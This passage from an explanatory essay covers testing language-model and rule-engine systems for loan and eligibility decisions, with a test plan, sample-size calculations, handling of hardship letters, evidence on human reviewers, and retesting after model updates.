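Comparing 672 with 680 takes one line of code, costs almost nothing, and gives the same correct answer every time, whereas a language model could make a mistake.

The case for writing rules as code is stronger when the rules have several layers of exceptions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) compared language models with a rule engine built by their own company, Aethis. Three leading models made no mistakes on 99 cases under two fairly simple UK citizenship requirements. The two Claude models made mistakes on an invented law about spacecraft crews, while the third model, GPT-5.4, again made none. The law requires 500 flight hours and a licence, but it exempts people aged 60 or over except on orbital missions, and it exempts anyone with 1,000 hours. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly, but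 it always rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence.

A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately reduced the wrong rejections from seven to four but produced 20 wrong approvals. The rule engine scored 100%, but accuracy was measured against the same formal rules the engine ran. The score therefore shows that it executes rules faithfully, not that its authors understood the law. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that an incorrectly written rule would produce the same wrong result every time.

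The argument for using a language model is that lenders rarely start with three clean numbers and a one-line rule. Erste Bank's main lending policy runs to 50 pages and 90 numbered paragraphs. Voboril had Claude Opus 4.8 extract the requirements that apply to the contents of an application. Five runs produced 37 distinct rules, 33 of which appeared in every run. Staff can correct mistakes in such a list before anyone uses it, which is easier than looking for the same mistakes in thousands of separate decisions.

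A lender that receives verified figures for score, debts and income doesn't need a language model to decide. If the lender has to find those figures in bank statements, or find a layoff notice among 60 pages of attachments, a model may be useful enough to justify its errors, but code should still make the final comparison with the lender's rules.

### A test plan

The same tests work for all three designs. In the second design, the tester should compare the extracted facts as well as the decisions, because an error in a fact may not change the outcome until a borderline case. In the third, the tester should check the model's drafts separately from the underwriters' decisions.

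| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the same file again | The decision almost never changes | Frequent changes, which can hide or imitate other effects |
| Remove the story, or replace it with a neutral text | Approval rates stay within a margin fixed beforehand, and flips are no more common than on resubmission | A shift in approvals, or extra flips that cancel out |
| Change a decisive fact, such as the score from 672 to 700 | The decision changes, and so do the cited reasons | The decision stays the same, or the reply cites the wrong rule |
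| Place cases at the limit, with scores of 679, 680 and 681 | Only 679 fails | Any wrong answer |
| Add a valid, documented exception | The document changes the outcome, and a letter without it does not | The system ignores the document or accepts the unsupported story |
| Put the letter before the facts | Decisions and extracted facts stay the same | More changes than on resubmission |
| Vary the applicant's name | No group does consistently better or worse | A consistent gap in decisions, extracted facts or requests for documents |

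The first test gives the baseline for the others. It is needed even at a temperature of zero. Morla and colleagues sent a model three identical requests at that setting and got two different actions.

Test cases that fall exactly on a rule's threshold can expose errors that ordinary cases miss. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused an insurance claim on a £500 million project under a rule that applied to projects of £500 million or more, although it accepted an otherwise identical claim at £800 million. Testers should also vary how numbers are written in the file, because a model may handle "40%" correctly but make mistakes with "two fifths of income".

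The exception test should use documents that look like those in real files. The Erste Bank prototype flagged 11 of 13 known policy exceptions. One miss was the confusion over old covenants. In the other, the model identified the exception but reported the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned the exception.

The order of the material in a file is worth testing separately because Chun and Elkins did not compare placing a letter before the facts with placing it after them. Priest found that reversing the order of the possible answers changed one system's probabilities nearly three times as much as resubmitting the same text did. That test reordered the answer options, not the file, so it only suggests that file order might matter.

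A tester who uses a model to write the alternative letters must check them. Priest's rewriting models were instructed to preserve every fact, yet two automated auditors found material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of a sample of the rewrites. If a neutral letter drops a mention of a layoff notice, a changed decision may be correct.

### How many cases

The usual formula for comparing approval rates in two separate groups of files is:

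n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of cases in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of the chosen size. For a shift from 35% to 38%:

n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.2356) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 4,030

Detecting a shift from 35% to 36% requires about 35,900 cases in each group. Detecting a shift a third as large requires about nine times as many.

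These figures are for detecting a shift. Showing that any shift is smaller than three points requires more cases, about 5,300 per group for an 80% chance of success if the true effect is zero. A lender that tests 200 files and finds "no significant difference" has little evidence that any shift is that small.

Running a few files many times does not solve the problem. Suppose a lender runs 200 files 20 times each, for 4,000 replies. The effective number of independent cases is:

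200 × 20 ÷ (1 + 19ρ)

ρ measures how alike the replies to one file are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Models usually repeat themselves on clear files, so ρ might be 0.9, in which case the 4,000 replies give about as much information as 221 independent cases. Toles and colleagues found a similar pattern even when they changed the documents. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong on a second set of documents if it had answered that question wrongly, rather than correctly, on the first. Most of its mistakes were misunderstandings, which repetition does not average out.

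Submitting each file both with and without the story saves far more work, because differences between applicants drop out. The number of pairs is then roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × flip rate ÷ drift²

With a flip rate of 5%, a lender needs about 440 different files to detect a drift of three percentage points and about 3,900 to detect a drift of one. The lender won't know its flip rate in advance, so it should run a pilot first and allow for a higher rate.

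When the rules require the lender to refuse a file, any approval is an error, so the lender can simply count errors. If it finds none in 300 different files, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since the upper limit of the 95% interval is approximately 3 ÷ n when n files produce no errors. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 files without an error. Past applications can supply this many test files with little work, because code can work out the correct answer wherever thresholds decide the case. People have to judge whether an unfinished assignment shows "substantial progress", so a university will have far fewer test cases for that rule.

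A test that records a score instead of a yes-or-no decision can be smaller. For name tests, Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three runs of each version. A test of that size would nearly always detect a shift in one group's scores equal to half the model's ordinary variation between runs. They warn that passing the test is not enough to approve a system for use, especially in triage, where false reassurance could lead to deaths.

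### Withholding the letter or sending it to a person

The simplest way to keep a hardship story from influencing a decision is to withhold it from the system that decides. If a lender's rules allow no exceptions and the decisive facts come from other documents, withholding the story removes nothing the rules need. But the lender may overlook evidence about credit history that Regulation B can require it to consider. In a grade appeal, the student's statement may be the main evidence, so withholding it would defeat the purpose of the appeal.

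Sending every letter to an underwriter who can grant exceptions preserves that evidence, but it gives an advantage to applicants who write well or get a sympathetic underwriter. Limiting the underwriter to exceptions in the rulebook reduces this advantage, but an applicant with a deserving case that the rulebook didn't foresee then gets nothing unless somebody has the authority to go further.

For most lenders, it seems best to have code decide from verified facts while a model or clerk reads the letter and lists any documents and factual claims that might matter under a rule. An underwriter checks the list and then corrects a fact, grants a named exception or leaves the decision alone. The model will miss some claims, which is another reason to have somebody read a sample of complete letters.

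A lender might instead have a model rewrite every letter in a neutral style. Priest tried this with consumer complaints. In GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the gap between writing styles associated with different education levels by 94% and the gap for social status by 87%, and the system remained almost as sensitive to the facts. But it reversed two gaps in another system and did not make individual decisions more stable. Rewriting also changes only the style, so any hardship story stays in the file.

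### What human reviewers add

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best field evidence on people reviewing loan recommendations. It covers about 18,500 loans that a Chinese small-business lender approved in 2024. An AI model, mainly a conventional credit model, recommended whether to lend and on what terms. A loan officer then met the applicant for about 30 minutes and made the final decision.

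The researchers estimate that the officers' decisions earned less than the AI's terms would have, by an average of 0.5% of the loan amount. The median difference was almost zero, and the officers did better on 52% of the loans. Overall, the officers didn't clearly improve or worsen the results, but a small number of their decisions were very costly.

The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans, but the main estimate assumes that the lender would have made those loans anyway, on the AI's terms. The comparison therefore does not show what would have happened if the AI had decided alone. The lender had brought officers back because a cap on interest rates led the AI to reject too many applicants, so it intended the officers to disagree with the AI often.

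Officers added more value when their notes contained information the AI lacked, such as a family's willingness to help with payments or an explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they had personal ties to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or worked at peak hours or just before dinner. These are correlations, but they suggest that an account of the borrower's circumstances can improve a decision when the rules allow an officer to use it, and that an officer with a target to meet is a poor safeguard against leniency.

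In July 2024, the lender began to count defaults explicitly when it evaluated officers. After that, the extra information helped more and most of the incentive problems had less effect, but complex applications and fatigue did more harm.

Over-reliance, or accepting a wrong recommendation, is the opposite problem. The 61% figure makes it unlikely that these officers approved whatever the AI recommended. But the study includes only approved loans, so it can't show how often they accepted a wrong refusal. Chen and colleagues suggest that tired officers may follow the AI without enough scrutiny, though they did not measure this separately. They also cite Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024), who found that people often discount an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than they are. None of this work tests how people respond to a language model's fluent explanation, which may be harder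 to doubt than a score alone.

A lender can measure both problems in its own staff. It could put 50 drafts with a misread income or score among 1,000 correct ones, then count how many errors the underwriters catch and how many correct drafts they make wrong. It could also ask underwriters to record a decision on a random sample of files before they see the drafts. An underwriter who refuses a loan at first and approves it after reading a persuasive draft is relying on the model, even if the underwriter signs the decision.

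The amount of checking left to people also matters. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), 76% of about 7,000 field checks across 200 applications needed no human intervention. The remaining 24% amounts to about eight fields per application. The Erste Bank prototype left about ten items per application for a person to resolve. Some were duplicates or false alarms, and reviewers who see too many false alarms may start to dismiss real problems.

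### Retesting after an update

A system that passes these tests can later change without any action by the institution. Simpson and colleagues repeated their spacecraft cases in April 2026 with the same prompt and model names. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 61 to 67 correct answers out of 68, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 to 60. Sonnet's change could easily be chance, but Opus's probably wasn't, because in March it had failed all 70 further attempts at the seven cases it got wrong. They could not retest GPT-5.3 because it was no longer available.

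Priest found no such drift in GPT-4o-mini. New decisions on identical complaints matched those from earlier in the autumn 97.2% of the time, and there was no change on average. If that is a system's normal variation, a lender that reruns 1,000 stored files should expect about 28 decisions to change, give or take 10. Sixty changes would be a reason to stop and investigate, even if the approval rate stayed the same.

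The lender should rerun the tests whenever the model, the prompt, the rules or the software that reads documents changes. It should also run them on a schedule, because a supplier may change a model without renaming it. Some test applications should stay the same so that results can be compared over time, and others should be new, because staff may have gradually tuned the prompt to the old ones. Until the new version passes, the lender needs either the old version or enough underwriters to decide applications without the model.
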